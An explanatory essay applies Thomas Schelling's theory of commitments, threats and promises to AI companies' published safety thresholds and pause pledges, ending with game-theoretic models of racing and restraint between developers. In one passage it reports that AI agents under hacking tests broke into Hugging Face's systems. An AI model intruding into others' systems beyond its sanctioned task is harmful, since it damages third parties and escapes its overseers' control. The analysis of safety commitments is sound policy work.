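# Public safety thresholds of AI developers and Schelling's theory of commitment: when a pledge restrains rivals and when it binds only its maker

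## What did Schelling mean by a commitment, a threat and a promise?

In the theory of strategy, a commitment is a visible step by which a person, company or government rules out some of its later choices, or makes those choices worse for itself, so that others adjust to it. The American economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly with haggling, strikes and nuclear war in mind, and economists and political scientists have built on it since. Since 2023, several companies that build AI models have announced that they will add safeguards, delay or stop if their models become dangerous enough. Such an announcement restricts the company if the company keeps it, and Schelling's theory helps to work out when it also changes what a competitor does.

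In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) stated the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a one-page memoir of 1993, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, where he read reviews of the founding book of game theory (the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose), though not the book itself. He then spent five years negotiating over foreign aid and military matters, and kept seeing the idea at work.

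The paradox comes from a feature of haggling. Any price between the least a seller would take and the most a buyer would pay is better for both than no sale. At any price in that range, at least one of them would have given way further to save the deal, and the other knows it. An inability to give way settles the final price, rather than wealth, cleverness or strength.

In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The seller knows this, so has no reason to believe the buyer's claim to be unwilling to pay more than $16,000. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them, so they would walk away. The seller can take $16,000 or nothing. The buyer gains from the bet even though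 it makes some outcomes worse for them and none better. A forfeit of only $1,000 would be too small, because the buyer would still come out ahead at any price below $19,000 and the seller could hold out for nearly that much.

### Binding one's own conduct

The bet fixes what the buyer will do, whatever the seller does. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) treated an unconditional commitment like this as equivalent to moving first. When moving first is an advantage, a player can gain it by committing before the other does.

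Slantchev (2014), in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, illustrates this with a numerical example of a crisis between two countries. Each chooses whether to escalate. If both do, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither does, both get 0. When neither country can bind itself, Slantchev's preferred prediction is that each escalates with a probability of one in five, which gives each an expected result of −0.2. But suppose the second country first makes it impossible for itself to back down, and the first country can see this. The first country will then lose 5 if it escalates and 1 if it doesn't, so it backs down and the second country gains 1.

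The danger is that both sides commit themselves. Schelling imagined two parties who bargain by post, each bound by an offer once they sign it. If two incompatible offers cross in the post, there is no sale, even though both parties wanted one.

### Binding one's response: threats, warnings and promises

Schelling treated a threat as a kind of commitment. Some commitments bind a person's own conduct, while others, including threats, bind the person's response to what somebody else does. He called a threat "a commitment to a strategy for second move", meaning that if you do this, I will do that. The threatened response has to be something the threatener would rather not carry out when the time comes, usually because it hurts both of them. If I threaten to blow us both to bits unless you close the window, he wrote, you know that I won't, unless I have somehow left myself no choice.

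Schelling preferred the word "warning" when the speaker would want to do the thing anyway. A householder who talks of calling the police on a trespasser is giving a warning, since a householder would want to do that, while one who talks of shooting the trespasser is making a threat. Schelling introduced the separate word in the book; in the 1956 essay he still used "threat" for both, though he observed that a firm that says it will cut its price if a competitor does is only communicating its incentives. A warning needs no commitment behind it, but it may need evidence, because the listener cannot always tell what the speaker's interests are.

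An AI company that says it will stop work on a dangerous model may be describing what it would do anyway because it fears lawsuits or the model itself. Such a statement can be useful information, but it does not bind the company.

A promise is a commitment to reward someone for an act when one would be tempted to withhold the reward afterwards. Schelling introduced the idea with the "right" to be sued, which law textbooks list among a corporation's privileges. This liability gives a company the power to promise, because nobody would lend to it or sign a contract with it if there were no remedy when it failed to deliver. He also described a kidnapper who would like to release a prisoner, and a prisoner who would like to promise silence in return. Both would gain if the promise could be made binding, but they may search desperately for a way to do that and find none.

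Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives payoffs for a prisoners' dilemma in which two players can each be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly they get 30 each, and if both are aggressive they get 20 each. A player who is aggressive towards a friendly one gets 50 and leaves the other with 0. If one player moves first and the other replies, the second does better by being aggressive whatever the first has done (50 against 30, or 20 against 0). The first player expects this and is aggressive too, so they get 20 each. If the second player can make a binding promise to answer friendliness with friendliness, the first player can expect 30 from being friendly and 20 from being aggressive, and so is friendly. Each player then gets 30 instead of 20. The promise has to be binding because the second player could still get 50 by breaking it.

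Slantchev points out that a threat burdens its maker if it fails to change the other side's behavior, because the maker then has to carry it out, while a promise burdens its maker if it succeeds.

Threats and promises are hard to separate in practice, and Schelling admitted that the exact definition of a promise was not obvious. A government cannot bring spies out of hiding merely by threatening to hunt them down; it also has to promise immunity to those who come forward. Schelling concluded that threat and promise were best thought of as "names for different aspects of the same tactic". Even a simple threat like "One more step and I shoot" contains an assurance, because it works only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot.

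### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence means keeping another party from acting by making it expect a worse outcome if it does. A threat can also aim to make the other party act. English had no settled word for this, so Schelling proposed "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*.

Schelling used cars to explain the difference between deterring someone and forcing them to act. If I park across your path, I deter you from driving on, because we collide only if you keep going. Making me move by threatening to ram me is harder. You must already be driving too fast to brake, so that only I can prevent the crash.

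A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and ideally is never carried out. A compellent threat needs a deadline, or the other side can keep putting off compliance, and the deadline must leave enough time to comply. The demand also needs more detail, because "go back", unlike "stay where you are", leaves open how far. The side that compels often has to start the painful action before it gets anything in return, since starting may be the only way to commit itself. It therefore needs an action it can bear until the pressure works. Its assurances are also harder to believe. A side that deters confirms its assurance every day that nothing happens, whereas a side that compels has to persuade the other in advance that giving way will not bring a second demand.

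Schelling thought that getting an opponent to stop something already under way was partly compellence, because the opponent has to change course. Demanding that AI competitors slow down fits this description, since they are already training more capable models. Demanding that they keep out of a line of development nobody has begun would be closer to deterrence. Slantchev adds that deterrence usually works best with a threat, and compellence with a promise. Threats are therefore probably not the best way to slow a competitor in AI.

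### A threat worked through from the end

A small game shows why a threat fails without commitment and what commitment changes. The sender of a threat wants a rival to hold back. The rival moves first and either holds back or races. If the rival races, the sender either accepts this or punishes the rival, which hurts them both. Higher numbers are better.

| What happens | Sender gets | Rival gets |
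|---|---|---|
| The rival holds back | 3 | 1 |
| The rival races and the sender accepts it | 1 | 3 |
| The rival races and the sender punishes it | 0 | 0 |

Backward induction solves such a game by starting from the last choice and reasoning back to the first. If the rival races, the sender chooses last. Accepting brings the sender 1 and punishing brings 0, so the sender accepts. The rival can foresee this, so it expects 3 from racing and only 1 from holding back, and it races. The sender ends with 1 and the rival with 3, however loudly or often the sender threatened punishment.

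Now suppose that before the rival moves, the sender arranges to lose 2 if it ever accepts racing, perhaps through a bet, a contract or a reputation at stake. Accepting now brings the sender 1 − 2 = −1, while punishing still brings 0, so the sender would punish. The rival would get 0 for racing and 1 for holding back, so it holds back, and the sender gets 3. The sender avoids the penalty because it never accepts racing, and it inflicts no punishment because the rival never races. Schelling observed that a threatener is less likely to have to act when it is more certain that it would.

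The threat works only if the penalty for failing to carry it out is large enough. Suppose the sender loses only half a point by accepting. Accepting still gives it 0.5, which is better than 0, and the rival knows this. So the rival races, and the sender accepts and ends with 0.5 instead of the 1 it would have had without the threat. In this game, a commitment that is too weak is worse than none. Schelling drew the same conclusion from a similar example, in which any penalty of 2 or less was just a loss the player inflicted on itself.

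A threat can work even if the rival is unsure it will be punished. If the rival puts the probability of punishment at *p*, it expects 3(1 − *p*) from racing and 1 from holding back, so it holds back once *p* is above two thirds. The sender also takes a risk by binding itself completely, because it gets 3 if the rival heeds the threat and 0 if not. That is better than a certain 1 only if the chance of the rival heeding it is above one third.

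A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the sender more than the rival. Schelling held this against Luce and Raiffa, who thought in their 1957 textbook of game theory that a plausible threat had to hurt the rival more. Suppose punishing leaves the sender with −10 and the rival still with 0. The rival still gets 0 for racing and 1 for holding back, so the threat works if it binds the sender. But punishing is now the sender's better choice only if the penalty for not punishing is more than 11, so a drastic threat needs a much larger penalty to be believed.

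The game theory of the 1950s had trouble with this reasoning, natural as it seems today. Most of it, as Myerson explains, studied how much each group of players could secure by cooperating, which left out the order of moves. John Nash set out the Nash equilibrium in 1951, but it became the dominant tool only after others had extended it in the 1960s and 1970s. It is a set of plans in which no player can gain by changing only its own plan, and in its original form it does not rule out empty threats. In the game above, without any penalty, the rival's plan to hold back and the sender's plan to punish if the rival races form a Nash equilibrium, even though the threat is empty. The rival cannot gain by racing, given the sender's plan, and the sender cannot gain by changing a plan that it never has to use.

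The German economist Reinhard Selten supplied a stricter test, subgame perfection, which Econlib, an online economics library, dates to 1965. It requires each player's plan to be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players never expect to reach. The plan "Punish if the rival races" fails the test at such a point. Selten shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 1994, and the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* mentioned equilibria that rest on threats or promises when explaining the purpose of this work. Myerson traces the line of work back to Schelling. By 1964, Selten had noted in print Schelling's questions about how people bind themselves. Under Selten's test, a threat is credible if the speaker would find it best to carry it out, or would be forced to.

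### Visible, and hard to undo

The penalty in the game works by changing the sender's own payoffs. Schelling described commitments, threats and promises alike as a player reducing some of its own payoffs "visibly and irreversibly", and both conditions are required.

The other side must see the commitment before it chooses. Slantchev uses the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a device that will automatically destroy life on earth after a nuclear attack, but has not yet told the Americans, so the device cannot deter them. Telling people is often not enough either, because they need evidence that the commitment exists. A signed cheque sent by post can provide proof that a telephone call cannot. The other side must also be able to see whether the commitment has been kept. Schelling recalled that in 1950 the agency running the Marshall Plan, the American programme of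 aid to Europe, declared that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. The plan was not believable because the agency had not settled what each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything.

A commitment must also be hard for its maker to undo. In the example of the bet on the house, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party gets nothing if the buyer pays $16,000, so any offer looks good. A threat is even more likely to be undone after it has failed, because once the rival has raced, punishment can no longer prevent anything and both sides would like to avoid it. The rival can foresee this too. Schelling therefore advised leaving as little as possible to judgment, because a vague limit or a visible loophole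 weakens the threat from the day its maker announces it. In the 1966 chapter, he blamed most failures of deterrence on somebody having spotted an "option" that the American government had neglected to close off. Contracts, public embarrassment and other means might close off such options for an AI company, but they need separate treatment.

But Schelling doubted the wisdom of defining a transgression by one precise threshold when the harm builds up in steps, because an opponent can advance by steps too small to justify the full response. A threat to do a little harm at each step may be easier to believe than a threat to do something terrible when a single line is crossed. He also pointed out that the best defence against a threat is to act before anyone makes it. If a rival has already bound itself to race, a threat cannot deter it and can only ensure that both sides suffer.

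Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations had no simple, universal way of making commitments, and that most of the available ways were ambiguous or uncertain. He therefore treated the subject as a largely empirical question of who can commit, by what means, and whether the other side will understand the commitment.

### Three terms from AI

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A model is the system produced by running a learning program over huge amounts of data on many thousands of specialised chips, and its makers often discover what it can do only by testing it. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, named in advance, at which the developer says it will act. The ability might be giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, or doing the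 work of AI researchers without people. A pause is a temporary halt, which can take different forms. A developer may stop training a new model, train it but hold back its release, or release nothing to the public while its own staff keep using the model to build the next one. These forms differ greatly for a competitor, because a company that delays only its release can go on improving its technology in the meantime.

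## What do AI developers' safety thresholds commit them to?

To place a pledge among Schelling's categories, it helps to ask whose act triggers it, who is worse off when the maker carries it out, whether the maker would want to carry it out anyway, and whether a rival can avoid the consequence.

In the threat "One more step and I shoot", the other person's step is the trigger, and they can avoid the shot by standing still. Shooting would hurt both people, if only because the speaker may go to prison, and the speaker would rather not do it. If the speaker would want to shoot once the other person took the step, the statement would be a warning instead.

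Nearly all safety pledges by AI developers are self-triggered, meaning that they take effect when the developer's own models meet a certain condition.

### What the companies promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a voluntary agreement, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. As Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Seoul Summit*, they also promised that in the most extreme circumstances they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

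This promise is strong, but each company would decide for itself which risks were intolerable, as the law firm Freshfields noted in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. A company that sets its threshold high enough will never have to stop, although the signatories did agree to consult governments about the thresholds.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. By then, four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, eight contain conditions for halting development, and only seven contain both. All twelve provide for later changes. Anthropic published the first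 framework in September 2023 and has since withdrawn its original pledge to pause.

The frameworks differ considerably in how firmly their commitments are worded. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is among the firmer ones. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to improve itself, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level, it promises to "halt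 further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate.

Google DeepMind's wording is softer. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a set of protocols that "aims to address severe risks". It centers on critical capability levels, at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no countermeasures. In the first version, from 2024, Google wrote that if a model reached a warning level before the countermeasures were ready, it "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". This wording let the company choose a milder measure than a halt.

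Google has since added more steps to the process. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), version 3.0 introduced reviews before large internal rollouts as well as before release, in which staff must show that they have identified the risks and reduced them to an acceptable level. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels, which prompt an assessment and proportionate countermeasures before a model becomes critical, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. These steps make Google examine its models earlier, but Google still decides what risk is acceptable.

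In the texts that METR quotes, Meta says it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". A company that says it "may" do something has promised nothing, because it can choose not to without breaking its word. METR found conditions for halting deployment in xAI's framework, but none for halting development.

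But Meta's text has its own loophole. A model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. Meta could argue that a dangerous model isn't critical because another tool, perhaps a competitor's model, would enable the same catastrophe.

### Who decides that a model has crossed the line?

Schelling advised anyone making a threat to leave as little as possible to judgment, but the AI frameworks leave a lot to the judgment of the company that would have to stop.

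At OpenAI, test results go to a Safety Advisory Group made up of the company's own leaders. The group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by weighing all the available evidence, and it does not have to treat a test score as decisive. It then recommends what to do. OpenAI's top management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI also writes the standard that would end a halt at the Critical level, although it must then have adequate safeguards in place during development too.

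AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, found the new version clearly better than the old one. But it objected that OpenAI generally did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right if a commitment has to remove its maker's freedom to choose, because OpenAI kept most of that freedom. OpenAI also left the hardest part for later. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, when one of them might already have done so, it was still announcing that it would "evolve" the framework, and by early November it had not published a new version.

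Still, a loosely worded pledge can affect what a company does, if the people running the company take it seriously.

### Who pays when a company keeps its pledge?

OpenAI's model Astra is the best test so far of a threshold for stopping development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. In tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and now judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

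OpenAI bore most of the burden. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company's largest planned training run was on hold, and a significant number of other tasks had stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems. Monitoring the models took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Customers were affected a little too, because the new safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Competitors had none of these burdens and could use the weeks of delay to catch up or get further ahead.

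It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have done all this without a framework. Shortly before, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI attributes a two-week pause in some of its most advanced training to that incident, not to the Critical threshold. The break-in gave OpenAI plenty of reasons to stop and improve its security, whatever it had promised.

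The extra restrictions on Astra follow the framework more closely. Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The framework probably made some difference, though outsiders cannot separate its effect from that of the incident. But development slowed rather than stopped, and many readers would have expected more from the phrase "halt further development".

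OpenAI describes the framework as a guide for "planning what our company would do" as dangerous capabilities emerge. It resembles one of Schelling's warnings to the extent that it sets out what OpenAI would want to do anyway. It restricts OpenAI only when stopping is no longer in the company's interest, for example when a model looks profitable, its safeguards are late and a competitor is about to release something similar.

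Google's pledge covers releases too, and a developer gives up less by withholding a release than by stopping development. In September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Such a restriction costs Google sales but need not delay its next model.

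### The pledges side by side

The table applies the four questions to these pledges and, for comparison, to the threat from the small game in the previous section. The least certain answers are those on whether a company would act anyway, which is a matter of judgment.

| Pledge | Operative words | What triggers it? | Who bears the cost? | Would the maker do it anyway? | Can a rival avoid the consequence? |
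|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to punish a rival that races | "will" | The rival races | Both | No, unless it is bound | Yes, by holding back |
| Seoul commitments | "not develop or deploy" | The company cannot keep its model's risks below its own threshold | The company | Sometimes, if the model also endangers the company | No |
| OpenAI, High level | "do not deploy" | OpenAI's model reaches the level without adequate safeguards | OpenAI | Often, because misuse would bring lawsuits and bad publicity | No |
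| OpenAI, Critical level | "halt further development" | OpenAI's model reaches the level before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI | In part, judging by Astra | No |
| Google DeepMind | "aims to address" | Google's model reaches a critical or tracked level | Google | Probably, because Google chooses the response | No |
| Meta | "will stop development" | Meta's model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Meta | Less likely, because stopping development is expensive | No |
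| xAI | "may utilize" | xAI's model reaches a threshold, if xAI chooses to apply it | xAI | Yes, because it is free not to | No |

### Why these pledges are not threats to rivals

A threat works by making one of the rival's choices worse. In the small game, racing gave the rival 3 without a believable threat and 0 with one, which is less than the 1 it got from holding back.

Suppose instead that the sender makes a self-triggered pledge to pause if its own model turns out to be dangerous. Assume a 50% chance of that, and that a pause is worth 1 to the rival, which gains time. The rival now expects 3.5 from racing and 1.5 from holding back, so racing is still better by 2, as it was before the pledge. The difference is the same at any other probability, because the pause is equally likely whatever the rival does.

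The example assumes that a pause is worth as much to a rival that holds back as to one that races. If it is worth more to one that races, the pledge makes racing even more attractive. If the rival is racing mainly because it fears falling behind, a pause might ease that fear. Either way, the rival would be reacting to the pause itself, not to a punishment it could avoid by behaving differently.

A rival has some influence over when another company reaches a threshold, because releasing strong models can push that company to build stronger ones sooner. But the resulting pause would delay the company that made the pledge and help the rival. A rival that understood the pledge would therefore have a reason to trigger the pause, whereas a threat is meant to give the rival a reason to avoid the threatened outcome.

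The pledges are not promises to rivals in Schelling's sense either, because they do not reward anything that a rival does. This is true even of the Seoul commitments, which many competitors signed together. Each company made a promise about its own models, and none made it conditional on the others keeping theirs, so the agreement gives nobody a way to punish a defector. Some companies have since added clauses about competitors. OpenAI's, for instance, allows it to relax its own safeguards after a rival's reckless release, but relaxing them does not hurt the rival.

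A self-triggered pledge most resembles the buyer's bet in the example of the house, since both restrict what their maker will do. But the bet left the seller with no better option than to accept the buyer's price, while a developer's pledge to pause leaves its competitors free to continue.

### What are the pledges for, then?

Deterring competitors was not the frameworks' stated purpose, so it would be unfair to call them failed threats. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained the reasoning in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He called the pledges "if-then commitments": if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if necessary until they are.

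Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach someone through making a weapon of mass destruction. A company would be allowed to deploy such a model only in ways that would reliably prevent even a determined person from getting that advice, and to store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company unable to meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky thought that in practice the company would probably have to pause development when the first warning signs appeared.

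Karnofsky expected if-then commitments mainly to help companies try out rules that governments might later adopt, and plan which protections they would need and by when. Such commitments might also appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Those who expect dangerous models soon would expect protections soon, while those who expect such models late or never would expect the commitments to require little more than testing.

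The first benefit has largely been achieved. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. Both closely resemble the frameworks companies had already written voluntarily, although that does not prove that those frameworks led to the rules. When a law requires a company to follow its own framework, how strict the law is depends on what the company wrote.

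There is also some evidence that thresholds force companies to prepare, so a threshold can be useful even if the company never stops. Karnofsky cites a statement from Anthropic that its security and safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the next level. OpenAI set out extra protections in June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, and says it applied the same principle to Astra.

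### Who else is listening?

If competitors are not the main audience, several other groups might be. Governments asked for such pledges. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended setting thresholds in advance and being ready to pause if the protections were not in place. At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) published a progress report on its voluntary commitments and wrote that it looked forward to discussing safety with world leaders and civil society groups. A company may also hope that a voluntary pledge will dissuade a government from imposing stricter rules.

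Staff are another audience for a developer's safety thresholds, and they can check more than outsiders can. OpenAI lets any employee report a possible violation of its framework and, with some limits, request a summary of a model's test results. Employees who joined a company partly because of its safety policy may complain or leave if the company ignores it.

Customers can learn from a framework what protections to expect. They can also learn that a new model may arrive late or with some abilities restricted. Investors have reason to care about the cost of these delays, but also about the disasters and lawsuits that a delay might prevent, so a pledge may attract some investors and worry others.

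These groups can punish a developer for breaking its word, which a competitor usually has little reason to do. They might also indirectly extend a pledge's influence to competitors. Karnofsky hoped for a "race to the top", in which developers would compete to have the best protections, but he assumed that nobody could develop or deploy a powerful model without strong ones. Somebody has to enforce that, perhaps a regulator, or large customers who refuse to buy from a careless developer. Otherwise a developer that skips the protections can get its model to market first.

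## When does one developer's restraint change what a rival chooses?

A pledge that does not threaten a rival can still influence it, because one developer's restraint may change what the other gains by racing. The calculation in the previous section left out this effect. If the rival can see the pledge and is certain that its maker will keep it, the rival may slow down, carry on as before or speed up, depending on the payoffs.

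### The same pledge in three games

Three standard games produce these different reactions. In each, two developers choose between restraint and racing, and higher numbers are better.

| Game | Both restrain | One restrains and the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 0 for the restrained developer, 4 for the racer | 1 each |
| Stag hunt | 3 each | 0 for the restrained developer, 2 for the racer | 1 each |
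| Chicken | 3 each | 1 for the restrained developer, 4 for the racer | 0 each |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. In Myerson's version, both therefore race and get a payoff of 1. If one binds itself to restraint, the other still races, so the one that pledged gets 0 and its rival gets 4.

The stag hunt is named for hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In this game, each developer does best by matching the other's choice. A developer that puts the probability of the other's restraint at *p* expects 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing, so it restrains only if *p* is above one half. Two developers that distrust each other can therefore both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. If a rival believes a developer's pledge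 of restraint, its *p* rises to 1. It then expects 3 from restraint and only 2 from racing, so it restrains without any threat or reward.

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Mutual racing is the worst outcome, so a developer wants to race only if the other restrains. Slantchev's crisis between two countries has the same structure, and there the country that bound itself to escalate came out ahead. A developer that pledges restraint comes out behind. If neither developer can bind itself and both reason alike, each restrains with a probability of one half and expects a payoff of 2. Once one has pledged restraint, the other races for certain and gets 4, while the developer that pledged gets 1. AI development would resemble chicken if two reckless developers made a disaster almost certain but one alone did not, because one developer's restraint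 would then make racing safer for the other.

In all three games, both developers would rather restrain together than race together, so a developer that says it would welcome a general slowdown has not revealed which game it is in. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh take this to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, as in a stag hunt. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same thing, since it would also prefer a general slowdown to a general race.

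### Strategic complements and substitutes

In these games, the rival's choice depends on how much it gains by racing instead of restraining itself, and the other developer's restraint can change that gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival gains 1 by racing whether or not the other developer restrains itself. In the stag hunt, the other developer's restraint turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1. In chicken, it turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 1.

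Restraint is a strategic complement if more of it by one player makes restraint more attractive to the other, as in the stag hunt, and a strategic substitute if it makes restraint less attractive, as in chicken. The terms come from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985). *Multimarket Oligopoly* examines whether more aggressive play by one firm raises or lowers its competitors' marginal profitability, meaning what they earn from doing a little more themselves. It shows that competition on either price or quantity can produce complements or substitutes, depending on how customers respond to prices. Similarly, fierce competition among AI developers does not by itself determine how one would respond to another's restraint.

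A complement can also be too weak to change the rival's choice. Suppose that racing against a restrained developer in the prisoner's dilemma were worth 3.5 to the rival instead of 4. Restraint would then be a complement, because it would cut the rival's gain from racing to 0.5 from 1, but the rival would still race. If developers can choose how fast to go, however, and not just whether to race, even a weak complement may slow a rival a little.

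*The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1984) named the strategies that follow from this distinction. *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, a short online summary, illustrates them with Philips, which had to decide in 1982 whether to build a compact disc factory in the United States when Sony might build one too. A large factory would commit Philips to being tough, which is profitable if it keeps Sony out (the "top dog" strategy). A small one would commit it to being soft, which is profitable if Sony feels less threatened and is soft in return (the "fat cat" effect). But if softness would only make Sony tougher, Philips should avoid committing to it and keep a "lean and hungry look".

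A safety pledge commits its maker to compete less aggressively. If the maker cares only about its competitive position, the pledge helps when rivals respond to restraint with more restraint of their own (strategic complements) and hurts when they respond with less (strategic substitutes).

*A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 1999) points out that this rule assumes the commitment has no direct effect on the competitor's reaction function, which is the competitor's best reply to each thing the firm might do. A pause in AI development could have such an effect, because the developer might publish safety research that makes racing less dangerous for everybody, or lose impatient engineers to the rival. Either could encourage the rival to race even if restraint alone would have slowed it down.

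### When both developers share the danger

The payoffs in the three games are invented. To find out which game developers are in, we have to work out the real payoffs from the profits and dangers of faster development. *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), an early attempt, let each developer choose once how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Fudenberg and Koh note that such a model cannot show how one developer reacts to what it sees another do.

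*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), a second paper by the same two economists, models two firms that can each change their speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the capability frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. The safety threshold is the highest capability that the world can handle safely at the time, not a threshold that a company sets for itself. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions improve.

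While the frontier is above the safety threshold, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits has a hazard rate of λ. A hazard rate of 0.1 a year means a chance of nearly 10% over a year. Before any disaster, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at the rate exp(α*A* − β*B*). Each unit of progress by the firm raises its profits at the proportional rate α, and each unit by its rival lowers them at the rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance by the same amount.

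Suppose that the hazard is constant above the safety threshold, and that both firms start exactly at the threshold. They could pace, which means developing at speed *g* so that they never rise above it. Their profits then grow at the rate *g*(α − β), and there is no danger. A stream of profits that starts at 1 a year and grows at a constant rate is worth 1 divided by the difference between the discount rate *r* and the growth rate. Joint pacing is therefore worth

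1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If both firms race, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as extra discounting would. Joint racing is worth

1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is at least as good as racing if its denominator is no larger. The discount rate appears in both denominators and drops out, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left side is the danger the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the profit growth they give up. If α − β is 0.2 and *g* is 0.5, the cutoff is 0.1. With a discount rate of 0.3, for example, joint pacing is worth 5 at any hazard. Joint racing is worth 6.67 at a hazard of 0.05, but only 4.55 at 0.12.

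A second cutoff is (1 − *g*)α. It applies when a firm is slightly ahead, right at the safety threshold, and its rival races regardless. If the firm slows from speed 1 to speed *g*, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α but avoids the hazard λ until the rival catches up. The firm does better by slowing down, even against this rival, if λ is above the cutoff. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, which fit the example, this second cutoff is 0.15.

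The two cutoffs create three regions:

- Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium, and permanent joint pacing from a level start is not. (This result is for strategies that depend only on the current state of the race, not on its history.)
- Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race.
- Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

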